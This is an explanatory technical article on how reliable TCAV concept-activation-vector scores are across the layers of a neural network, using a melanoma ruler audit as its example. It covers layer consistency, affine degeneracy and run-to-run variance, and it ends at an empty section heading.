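# Reliability of concept-based explanations for neural networks across layers

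## How a concept score is computed at one layer of a network

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms people already use, such as stripes, redness or an atypical pigment network in a mole. The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, introduced TCAV and applied it to everyday photographs and to a classifier for diabetic eye disease. For one concept and one class, TCAV gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that, for most images of the class, a small push towards the concept inside the network raises the output for that class. The analyst must choose the one internal layer where the push happens.

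An auditor may want to know whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ruler that doctors sometimes lay beside a mole before photographing it. The ruler has no bearing on whether the mole is malignant, but rulers may appear more often beside moles that worried someone. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite a certified network that picked up a similar cue. Its melanoma scores rose when the skin carried surgical ink marks, and its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) ran TCAV for the ruler on their own melanoma classifier. The score indicated that a ruler pushed the output towards malignant at one layer and away from it at a later layer, so they could draw no conclusion.

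The photographs in such audits come from dermoscopy, in which a doctor views a lesion through a lit magnifier that reveals structure below the skin's surface. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) releases large public collections of these photographs, which many groups use to train melanoma classifiers. Another collection, Derm7pt, has expert labels for the seven structures of the 7-point checklist, a scoring aid for melanoma: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation, regression structures, blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules. Audits commonly train the classifier on ISIC and take the concept examples from Derm7pt. The checklist does not include rulers, so Nicolson and colleagues labelled those by hand.

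### Layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier is a chain of functions. The image enters as a grid of pixel values, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last step produces one number per class, called a *logit*, which can be converted into a probability. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. Earlier layers are those nearer the input.

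A network can be split after any layer $l$ into a function $f_l$, which maps an image $x$ to its activation $f_l(x)$, and a function $h_{l,k}$, which maps that activation to the output for class $k$. Splitting at a different layer gives different functions, although the whole network stays the same.

A layer's activations can form a very long vector. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 1,024 grids of 14 by 14 numbers late in its third stage, and TCAV flattens these into a vector with 200,704 entries.

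The gradient of a class output with respect to the activation is a vector of the same length as the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The back piece usually contains non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, so the gradient differs from image to image. Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. They show which parts of an image the output is sensitive to, but the viewer has to work out what those parts contain.

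### From example images to a score

The analyst first picks a layer. Kim and colleagues scored every layer of GoogLeNet but only the last three of Inception V3. Nicolson and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every layer of a large network. They prefer layers near the output because earlier activations may hold more information that is irrelevant to the prediction, and because later layers tend to represent complex concepts better. These are sensible reasons to choose a late layer, but they don't identify a specific one.

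The probe sets are the example images that define the concept. Images in the positive set $P_C$ show the concept $C$, and images in the negative set $N$ do not. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, collected from a search engine, and found that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The negative set usually holds random images, so a CAV for stripes separates stripes from everything else. If the negative set instead holds examples of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes, the CAV separates stripes from other textures.

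The analyst passes both sets through $f_l$ and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points to the positive side. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) lists the usual methods as a linear support vector machine, logistic regression, and the difference-of-means CAV, which needs no training and is the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one. CAV accuracy is the share of held-out probe images that the classifier puts on the correct side.

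For each image of the class under study, the analyst then computes the concept sensitivity, the directional derivative of the class output along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The formula gives the rate at which the class output changes as the activation moves a tiny distance towards the concept. The right-hand form takes little compute because it needs only the gradient and a dot product.

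The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, and a score near 0.5 indicates no consistent influence. A score near 0 usually indicates a negative influence, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero also counts as "not positive", so a concept with no effect can also score 0.

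The last step guards against meaningless CAVs. Even two sets of unrelated photographs yield a CAV, because with 200,704 coordinates and a hundred or so images, a flat boundary that splits the training images perfectly almost always exists. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with fresh random images in the negative set. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests.

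Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept. For comparison, they train further CAVs on pairs of random image sets and compute TCAV scores with those. They then compare the two groups of scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. The null score is the mean of the random group's scores and is usually close to 0.5.

Repeated runs are necessary because the score varies between them. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. But every CAV in such a series uses the same positive images, so the test accounts only for chance in the draw of random images and cannot reveal a badly chosen positive set, however many times it is repeated. A significant result at one layer also guarantees nothing about the layer before or after it.

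### Ten images worked through

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons and the CAV for "ruler" is $v=(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1. Ten melanoma images give the following made-up gradients for the melanoma output.

| Image | Gradient | Concept sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.30 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.10 | yes |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.08 | yes |
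| 5 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.26 | yes |
| 6 | (0.0, 0.2) | 0.16 | yes |
| 7 | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.06 | yes |
| 8 | (−1.0, −0.5) | −1.00 | no |
| 9 | (−0.5, −1.0) | −1.10 | no |
| 10 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.00 | no |

For image 4 the sum is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.08. Seven of the ten sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.7, and an analyst would read it as evidence that rulers push the output towards melanoma.

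The average sensitivity is −0.19 because three strong negative effects outweigh seven weak positive ones. The score does not reflect this because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. The sensitivities for images 4 and 7 are also so close to zero that a slightly different CAV would flip their signs and lower the score to 0.5.

Suppose five CAVs trained with different random images give scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and five random CAVs give 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The means are 0.70 and 0.50, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.045. A two-sample t-test therefore gives $t \approx 4.5$ with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.002, which is significant. The test confirms that the share of positive signs is reliably above the null score at this layer, but it does not assess the negative average.

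The penultimate layer is the last one before the linear map that produces the class outputs, so its back piece is $h_{l,k}(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$, with fixed weights $w_k$. The gradient is $w_k$ for every image, so all ten sensitivities would equal $w_k\cdot v$, and the TCAV score of a single CAV could only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave this layer out of their experiments on everyday photographs for that reason. In their ResNet-50 it is called layer 4.2. The later of the two layers in the ruler case has the same name, so the ruler score there is presumably an average of zeros and ones.

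### Three questions behind the word "uses"

An auditor who asks whether a network uses the ruler could mean any of these:

- Is the concept encoded at this layer, so that somebody could read it off the activations?
- Does the class output respond when the activation moves along the CAV?
- Would the prediction change if somebody added a ruler to the photograph, or took one away?

A CAV's accuracy is evidence of whether a layer encodes a concept. Kim and colleagues used it to estimate where in a network each concept first becomes available. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects rose towards the output. They rightly treat these accuracies as lower bounds, since a layer may encode a concept in a form that a linear boundary cannot separate. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept to predict a class. For example, activations can carry the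 colour of the background through most of the network even if the class output does not depend on it.

The TCAV score is evidence of how the model's output responds to small changes in a layer's activations along the concept's direction. Schnoor and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the sensitivity scores show whether a concept is "being used for the model's prediction". That reading is generous, because the derivative describes only an infinitesimal step in one direction, and the analyst names that direction based on the probe images. If most ruler photographs in the positive set also show large dark moles, the CAV may encode both, which is called entanglement, and the score will then mix sensitivity to rulers with sensitivity to moles.

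Neither number measures how the class output would change if a ruler were added to the photograph. Let $\delta$ be the change in the activation when the ruler is added. If $\delta$ is small, the output changes by roughly $\nabla h\cdot\delta$, whereas TCAV records the sign of $\nabla h\cdot v$. These two quantities can differ in sign, because training the classifier only makes $v$ and $\delta$ point in broadly the same direction. With $v=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ as before, $\delta=(0.9,\ 0.1)$ and a gradient of $(0.5,\ -0.5)$, the CAV detects the ruler easily ($v\cdot\delta=0.62$). The concept sensitivity is −0.10, but adding the ruler raises the output by about 0.40.

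This matters when layers disagree, because encoding and response can differ from layer to layer, while the change in the output after somebody removes the ruler is the same whichever layer the analyst examines. In the ruler case, the CAV accuracies at the two layers differed by less than 1%, so the concept was about equally readable at both. The scores showed different responses at the two layers, but nobody had yet altered a photograph to test the effect of removing the ruler.

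Researchers disagree somewhat about how causal TCAV is. Kim and colleagues class it as a perturbation method because it changes activations and observes the result. Rahman and colleagues hold that it measures association, and that when concepts occur together, an association with one can be mistaken for an association with another. Each description fits a different part of the procedure. The derivative correctly measures how the later layers respond to a small change in activations along a given direction. But that direction comes from a classifier fitted to example images, and the correlations in those images undermine the causal claim.

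The direct way to measure a concept's effect is to edit the image, which is difficult. Rahman and colleagues trained an image generator with one control for each of the seven checklist structures, so that they could increase one structure at a time and see how the melanoma output changed. This measures a concept's causal effect only if each control changes its own concept and little else. Their controls did not fully meet this condition, because the one for pigmentation also changed the blue-whitish veil.

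### Other concept methods and where the layer enters

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) separates concept-based methods that probe a trained network, such as TCAV, from architectures with the concepts built in. Both require someone to curate concept labels, though one branch of the field tries to avoid this.

Regression concept vectors suit concepts that vary in degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, measured properties such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a tissue image, and fitted those measurements to one layer's activations by least squares. The fitted vector points towards larger nuclei and replaces the CAV. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurement that the fit captures, is the counterpart of CAV accuracy and varies from layer to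 layer. Their relevance score is $R^2\times\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. Unlike the TCAV score, it takes the magnitude of the sensitivities into account. The choice of layer affects the score through both the quality of the fit and the gradients.

Concept discovery methods don't need labelled concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments at three resolutions, passes each segment through the network, and groups segments whose activations at one layer are close together. Each group becomes a concept and receives a TCAV score. The layer determines which concepts exist because it defines which segments count as alike. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception V3 and chose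 "mixed_8" as the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching textures and colours, and later ones, which are better at matching objects. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) describes a procedure that avoids this compromise by clustering at every layer separately, producing a different set of concepts for each.

A concept bottleneck model has a layer whose neurons represent chosen concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and train those neurons to match concept labels. The network has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image into concept values and $f$ turns those values into a prediction, so the prediction depends on the image only through the concept values. The designer chooses the layer when building the model, and an auditor has to work with that layer. Some later methods postpone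 the choice until after training. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that converts a layer of an already trained network, using only a small set of images with concept labels. A bottleneck shows how the prediction depends on the concept values, but a neuron labelled "ruler" may still respond to something else in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues cite experiments in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from regions far from the object it belonged to.

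## What can be proved about scores at two layers

The two ruler scores came from the same network, and the earlier layer feeds the later one, so one might expect a push towards "ruler" at the earlier layer to arrive at the later layer as a push towards "ruler". Nicolson and colleagues formally defined this property and proved that only a narrow class of functions can satisfy it. The property is stricter than agreement between TCAV scores, for which the chain rule gives a more useful condition.

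### The layer-consistency theorem

Call the earlier layer 1 and the later layer 2. Let $a$ be an image's activation at layer 1, and let $\phi$ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that the activation at layer 2 is $\phi(a)$. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the CAVs for one concept at the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs layer consistent if, for every input,

$$\phi(a+v_1)=\phi(a)+v_2 .$$

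The left side adds the concept at layer 1 and runs the result through the network to layer 2. The right side adds the concept directly at layer 2. When the two sides are equal, the rest of the network receives the same numbers, so both additions have the same effect on the prediction.

The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is continuous and differentiable and that neither CAV has zero length. Under those assumptions, the equality can hold only if

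$$\phi(a)=p(a)+Ma+b,\qquad p(a+v_1)=p(a),$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix, $b$ is a fixed vector, and $p$ is a periodic function that repeats each time the activation moves by $v_1$.

In the published proof, $v_2$ is the same for every input, so differentiating the definition with respect to $a$ removes it and leaves $\phi'(a+v_1)=\phi'(a)$. The derivative therefore repeats along $v_1$. Nicolson and colleagues then split the derivative into its average over one period and a remainder that averages to zero. Integrating the average gives the linear term, and integrating the remainder gives the periodic one.

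A shorter argument needs no derivatives. Choose any matrix $M$ with $Mv_1=v_2$, which always exists because $v_1$ is not zero, and define $p(a)=\phi(a)-Ma$. Then

$$p(a+v_1)=\phi(a)+v_2-Ma-v_2=p(a).$$

This version also covers the ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero. It changes the paper's condition from $M$ being non-zero to the exact requirement, $Mv_1=v_2$, because a non-zero matrix can still send $v_1$ to zero, and then $v_2$ would be zero too.

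The theorem restricts how $\phi$ changes along $v_1$ but not at right angles to it. With $v_1=(1,0)$, for example, the map $\phi(x,y)=x+y^2$ is not linear, yet adding $v_1$ to the input raises its value by exactly 1 from every starting point. So a non-linear step between two layers does not by itself rule out consistency, but non-linearity along the CAV does.

### Whether a real network can have this form

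Nicolson and colleagues point out that a neural network could in principle approximate such a function. They think its period is unlikely to match a CAV, but they do not prove it. For common networks, results on how networks behave far from their training data provide most of a proof.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear and has finitely many linear regions (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*). If the CAVs are consistent, then along a straight line from $a$ in the direction $v_1$, the quantity $\phi(a+tv_1)-tv_2$ repeats whenever $t$ grows by 1. Far enough along the line, the network enters its last region, where this quantity is linear in $t$. A linear function that repeats must be constant, so the quantity is constant in that region and, because it repeats, along the whole line. In a ReLU network, then, consistency at every point of activation space requires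 $\phi$ to be exactly linear along the CAV.

If the activation function levels off, no non-zero $v_2$ can satisfy consistency. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the output of a plain feedforward network with tanh activations approaches a constant as the input moves far from the origin. Consistency would require $n$ pushes at layer 1 to add $nv_2$ at layer 2, which grows without limit unless $v_2$ is zero. The same argument covers the sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Nicolson and colleagues reach that result by a longer calculation.

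One ReLU neuron is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the CAV adds 2 to the neuron's input:

| Input before the push | Input after the push | Change in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | −3 | 0 |

Consistency would require $v_2$ to equal 2, 1 and 0 at once, which is impossible. The first and third images require different values of $v_2$ even though the push switches neither neuron, because the first image's neuron stays on throughout and the third's stays off.

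The definition requires equality on every input, but these proofs also assume that $a$ can take any value. In practice, images produce only some of the possible activations. If the neuron above stayed on for every image in use, both before and after the push, a single $v_2$ would work for all of them. Nicolson and colleagues explicitly assume in their ReLU example that activations can take any value.

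How far real CAVs fall short must therefore be measured. Nicolson and colleagues use the consistency error, $\lVert\phi(a+v_1)-(\phi(a)+v_2)\rVert$, the distance between the two results at layer 2. They first shrink both pushes, typically to 1% of the average activation length at that layer, to stay within the range the network normally handles. Their trained CAVs had a non-zero error. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) applies the same measure to another kind of concept vector and finds the largest errors at layers 5 and 6 of its model. But a distance between activations does not show whether the class output goes up or down, which is all a TCAV score records.

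### Scores can agree without consistency

Layer consistency requires exact equality after a finite perturbation. TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative, which describes an infinitesimal perturbation. Neither property guarantees the other.

TCAV scores at two layers can be equal even when no consistent pair of CAVs exists. For example, a network might have one number $a$ at layer 1, its sigmoid at layer 2, and an output equal to the number at layer 2. No consistent pair exists because the sigmoid rises by 0.23 when $a$ goes from 0 to 1 but by only 0.03 when $a$ goes from 3 to 4. If both CAVs are 1, the concept sensitivity is still positive for every input at both layers because the sigmoid always increases, so both TCAV scores are 1.0.

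Conversely, perfectly consistent CAVs can give different scores at the two layers, at least in theory. If we replace the sigmoid with $\phi(a)=a+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi a)$ and keep both CAVs at 1, a push of 1 at layer 1 raises layer 2 by exactly 1 from any starting point, so the CAVs are perfectly consistent. The sensitivity at layer 2 is always 1, but at layer 1 it is $1+\pi\cos(2\pi a)$, which is negative for about 40% of the values of $a$. If the images are spread evenly over all values of $a$, the scores are about 0.6 at layer 1 and 1.0 at layer 2.

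This second case cannot occur in a ReLU network if consistency holds throughout activation space, because $\phi$ must then be linear along $v_1$ and the two sensitivities are equal wherever the derivative exists. Consistency is sufficient for agreement in such a network, but much stronger than necessary. The theorem is therefore good evidence that CAVs at two layers are different objects, but weak evidence that their scores will conflict.

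### When an input votes alike at both layers

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) lists two questions that the work on consistency leaves unanswered: why layers differ in sensitivity, and which layer an analyst should use. The chain rule gives a mechanical answer to the first. The derivation below uses only the definitions already given and is not a result from the thesis or the earlier paper.

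Write $q$ for the gradient of the class output with respect to the activation at layer 2. Write $J(a)$ for the Jacobian of $\phi$, the matrix of rates at which each number at layer 2 changes with each number at layer 1. The output as a function of layer 1 is $h_{1,k}(a)=h_{2,k}(\phi(a))$, so the two concept sensitivities are

$$S_1=q\cdot J(a)v_1,\qquad S_2=q\cdot v_2 .$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images whose sensitivity is positive. An image contributes equally to the scores at both layers when $q\cdot J(a)v_1$ and $q\cdot v_2$ are both positive or both non-positive.

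A small step along the earlier CAV, $v_1$, moves the layer 2 activations in the direction $J(a)v_1$, called the transported CAV here. Both sensitivities use the same gradient $q$, so they can disagree only if the transported CAV differs from $v_2$. The two vectors can differ for two reasons. The transported CAV usually varies from image to image, because $J(a)$ does, whereas $v_2$ is the same for all images. The analyst also fits $v_2$ separately, so it may differ from the transported CAV even where $J$ is constant.

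If the two vectors point the same way, the votes match whatever the gradient is. If they are at an angle of $\theta$ degrees, some gradients give votes of opposite sign. For a gradient in a uniformly random direction, the chance of a split vote is $\theta/180$, or one in three at 60 degrees, so even fairly similar vectors can often conflict. Gradients in a trained network are not random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

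Equal scores at two layers don't prove that the same images count toward both. The difference between the scores is the share of images that count only at layer 1 minus the share that count only at layer 2. For example, both scores are 0.5 if half the images count only at layer 1 and the other half count only at layer 2.

The choice of CAV also matters. Suppose $\phi$ is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant, so that $J$ is the same matrix $M$ everywhere. Then $\phi$ maps the mean activation of each probe set at layer 1 to its mean activation at layer 2. The difference-of-means CAV at layer 2 is therefore exactly $Mv_1$, and every image has the same sensitivity at both layers. Average pooling, which replaces each grid of numbers with its mean, is affine, so difference-of-means scores just before and just after it must agree if both layers use the same probe images. *E-TCAV* (Aslam,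 Chattha and colleagues, 2026) found near-perfect agreement there in ResNet-50 and Inception V3.

A CAV from a trained classifier has no such guarantee. Let $\phi$ multiply the second of two numbers by 10, and suppose the classifier at layer 1 weights both numbers equally, so $v_1=(1,1)$. To separate the images by the same rule, a classifier at layer 2 must have weights of $(1,\ 0.1)$, because the second number is ten times larger there. The transported CAV is instead $(1,10)$. If the gradient at layer 2 is $q=(1,-0.5)$, the gradient at layer 1 is $(1,-5)$, and the classifiers' CAVs give a sensitivity of $-4$ at layer 1 and $+0.95$ at layer 2.

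Logistic regression without a penalty behaves this way when the probe sets overlap. If a flat boundary can separate the sets perfectly, the fit depends on the margin or the penalty and may not match the transported CAV. So two layers with only a rescaling between them can give opposite scores, even though a consistent pair of vectors exists.

### A two-layer example

A network small enough to check by hand shows the opposite problem, where the CAVs are identical but the Jacobian changes. Layer 1 holds two numbers, $(x,y)$. Layer 2 holds $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x))$, and the class output is the sum of these two values, which equals the distance $|x-y|$.

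All the concept images are at $(3,0)$ on layer 1. Half the random images are at $(1,0)$ and half are at $(0,1)$. The second layer maps each of these three points to itself. The concept images therefore have mean $(3,0)$ and the random images have mean $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ at both layers, so the difference-of-means CAV is $(2.5,\ -0.5)$ at both.

The CAV separates the probe images perfectly at both layers. Its dot product is 7.5 for the concept images and 2.5 or −0.5 for the random ones, so any threshold between 2.5 and 7.5 separates them. Comparing the CAVs or their accuracies would show no difference between the layers.

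Now take ten images of the class under study, four with $x$ above $y$ and six with $x$ below $y$.

| Class images | Gradient at layer 1 | Sensitivity at layer 1 | Gradient at layer 2 | Sensitivity at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with $x>y$ | (1, −1) | 3.0 | (1, 1) | 2.0 |
| Six with $x<y$ | (−1, 1) | −3.0 | (1, 1) | 2.0 |

The TCAV score is 0.4 at layer 1 and 1.0 at layer 2. By the chain rule, the transported CAV is $(3,0)$ for the first four images and $(0,-3)$ for the other six. The fixed CAV at layer 2 gives the same sign as the transported CAV for the first four images and the opposite sign for the other six.

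For example, an image at $(1,3)$ has activation $(0,2)$ at layer 2 and output 2. Adding one-tenth of the CAV at layer 1 moves the image to $(1.25,\ 2.95)$ and lowers the output to 1.7. Making the same change at layer 2 moves the activation to $(0.25,\ 1.95)$ and raises the output to 2.2. The layer-2 sensitivity therefore measures the response to an activation that no image can produce, because $x-y$ and $y-x$ are never both positive.

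This makes the layer-1 score look more trustworthy, but that score is also limited. The first small step along the CAV lowers the output, even though moving the image all the way from $(1,3)$ to the concept's position at $(3,0)$ raises it from 2 to 3.

Repeating the test with different random images would not remove the conflict between the two scores. Suppose the share $r$ of random images at $(1,0)$ varies between runs. The CAV is then $(3-r,\ r-1)$. The sensitivity at layer 2 is still 2, and at layer 1 it is $4-2r$ or $-(4-2r)$, depending on the image. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, these signs never change, so every run gives a score of 0.4 at layer 1 and 1.0 at layer 2.

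The usual comparison with random CAVs doesn't help either. At layer 1, a CAV trained on two random sets with different values of $r$ scores 0.4 or 0.6, so the null score is about 0.5. With 30 runs of each kind, the concept's score of 0.4 is significantly lower by Welch's t-test. At layer 2, a random CAV gives a sensitivity of exactly zero, which isn't counted as positive, so the null score is 0 and the concept's score of 1.0 is higher in every run. An auditor who followed the standard procedure would report that the concept has a reliable negative influence at layer 1 and a reliable positive influence at layer 2.

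A linear support vector machine trained on the same probe images gives a CAV along $(1,0)$ at both layers, and the scores are again 0.4 and 1.0, so the conflict does not depend on the difference of means either.

### When only a linear map follows

No CAV trained at layer 2 in this example could give a score of 0.4. The gradient there is $(1,1)$ for every image, so the directional derivative along any given CAV has the same sign for all ten.

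The penultimate layer has the same property, and Aslam and colleagues state it as a general theorem. Whenever the rest of the network is affine, so that $h_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$, the constant gradient gives every image the sensitivity $w_k\cdot v$, and

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_k\cdot v>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They call this affine degeneracy and believe they are the first to present it formally. Nicolson and colleagues skip such layers because of it, but Aslam and colleagues use it to calculate a single dot product instead of a gradient for every image. The penultimate layer therefore takes little computation to use as a stand-in for the layers before it.

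The theorem applies to more than the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, only average pooling and a fully connected layer follow the last convolutional block. Both are affine, so the scores of that block are degenerate too. Dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, is inactive at prediction time and so doesn't affect this result. RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues also tested, has a non-linear step inside its classification head, so they had to take their scores after that step.

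Averaging over runs can hide the degeneracy. At a degenerate layer, the mean score is the share of runs in which $w_k\cdot v$ is positive. A mean of 0.5 therefore occurs when all the images respond positively in half the runs and none do in the other half, though a reader would normally take it to mean that about half the images respond positively.

The standard deviation gives the pattern away. If $s$ runs consist only of zeros and ones and have mean $m$, their sample standard deviation must be $\sqrt{m(1-m)\,s/(s-1)}$. Aslam and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class with 30 support vector machine CAVs per layer. The check fits their results well:

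| Layer | Mean score | Reported standard deviation | Standard deviation if every run is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, last block | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| ResNet-50, last block | 0.967 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| DenseNet-121, last dense layer | 0.452 | 0.340 | 0.506 |

The first two rows match a score of 1 in 16 and 29 of 30 runs, respectively. The DenseNet row cannot consist of only zeros and ones, which makes sense because that network still applies a ReLU after its last dense layer.

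TCAV ignores the size of each sensitivity, which matters most at such a layer. A dot product of 0.001 and one of 10 both give a score of 1 for the whole class, so a score of 1 there in a melanoma classifier isn't evidence of a strong effect.

The theorem holds for the logit but can fail for the probability, which also depends on the other classes. Suppose a melanoma classifier has one logit for melanoma and one for benign, and moving the activations towards "ruler" raises the first at a rate of 0.2 and the second at a rate of 0.5. The TCAV score for the melanoma logit is 1, but the predicted probability of melanoma falls. With two classes, the TCAV score for the probability is still 0 or 1, and it depends on the difference between the two weight vectors. With three or more, the direction of the probability's gradient varies from image to image, so scores between 0 and 1 are possible again.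 A single-logit classifier avoids the problem because its probability always rises with the logit.

The two conflicting scores for the ruler may therefore measure different things. The score at layer 3.4 depends on how the network responds to a particular set of melanoma photographs. If layer 4.2 is the last block of a standard ResNet-50, the score there depends only on the ruler CAVs and the final weights, so it would be the same for any other set of photographs.

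## How much scores vary when the same test is repeated

A difference in scores between two layers means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs at the same layer. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested the concept "striped" for the class "zebra" in Inception V3. One CAV at a late layer, mixed9, gave a positive concept sensitivity for 146 of 150 zebra photographs, a score of 0.97. Over 100 repetitions at that layer, using different random images and different subsets of the striped images, the average score was 0.48 and the standard deviation was 0.28. An auditor who ran the test only once could have reported that the concept had a positive influence for almost every photograph, although the average score shows no such influence.

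### Why the CAV is a random quantity

Each run uses the same concept images but new random images, so Wenkmann and Garreau treat the CAV as a random vector. They measure its variability by summing the variances of its coordinates.

The calculation is shortest for the difference-of-means CAV. Let $\bar x$ be the mean activation of the concept images, $\bar z$ the mean activation of $N$ random images, and $\Sigma_z$ the covariance matrix of the random activations. Then

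$$v=\bar x-\bar z,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}.$$

Only $\bar z$ changes between runs. Because it is an average over $N$ random images, its variance falls as $1/N$. Using ten times as many images cuts the variance by a factor of ten and the typical error by a factor of about three.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for penalized logistic regression as $N$ grows with the number of concept images fixed. For large $N$, the CAV's deviation from its limit is approximately normal, with covariance proportional to $1/N$. The proof assumes that the random activations surround the mean concept activation and have few extreme values. It also assumes that the CAV converges, so the theorem gives the speed of convergence but does not establish that a given CAV converges. A concept sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls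 as $1/N$.

They checked this on photographs, a table of income records, film reviews, and models that combine images with text. For each setting, they drew between 10 and 300 random examples, trained 50 CAVs at each sample size, repeated the procedure ten times, and fitted the curve $a/N+b$ to the variability. Under a pure $1/N$ law, $b$ is zero and the variability falls by a factor of 30 between 10 and 300 examples. At the earlier of the two ResNet-50 layers they tested, the fitted curves imply a factor of about 21 for difference-of-means CAVs, 7 for logistic regression, and 1.6 for the hinge loss used to train support vector machines.

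The last figure fits poorly with their summary that the variability of every kind of CAV falls roughly as $1/N$. This matters because the original TCAV software uses the hinge loss by default. The training procedure may be partly responsible. Martin found that this classifier could produce surprisingly different CAVs from identical images when only the optimiser's random seed changed. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the seed had almost no effect, but they tested it with logistic regression on the income records.

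### Why the score can stay noisy when the CAV has settled

A TCAV score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity to a concept, so even a tiny change in a sensitivity near zero can flip its sign and change the score. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that the sensitivity is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt N\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

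Suppose $\mu$ is one-twentieth of $\sigma$. The image counts as positive in 69% of runs with 100 random images, 84% with 400 and 98% with 1,600. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the chance is 50% however many random images are used, so the variance of the vote stays at 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

All images of the class share one CAV, so borderline images can flip together, and testing more images of the class does not average this away. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. Their fitted curves give these standard deviations for a single run:

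| Data and layer | Classifier | 50 random examples | Unlimited random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Photographs, CLIP vision layer 8 | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews, BERT encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Income records, input layer, concept "female" | Hinge loss | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The last column extrapolates from experiments that stopped at 300 examples. The noise in a score levels off at a fixed amount only if some sensitivities converge to exactly zero, but a very slow decline would look much the same over that range. In Schnoor and colleagues' bird experiments, the variance of the class score kept falling up to 400 examples, though more slowly than $1/N$. The difference between a plateau and a slow decline matters little in practice to an analyst with a few hundred random images.

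### Smooth votes in α-TCAV

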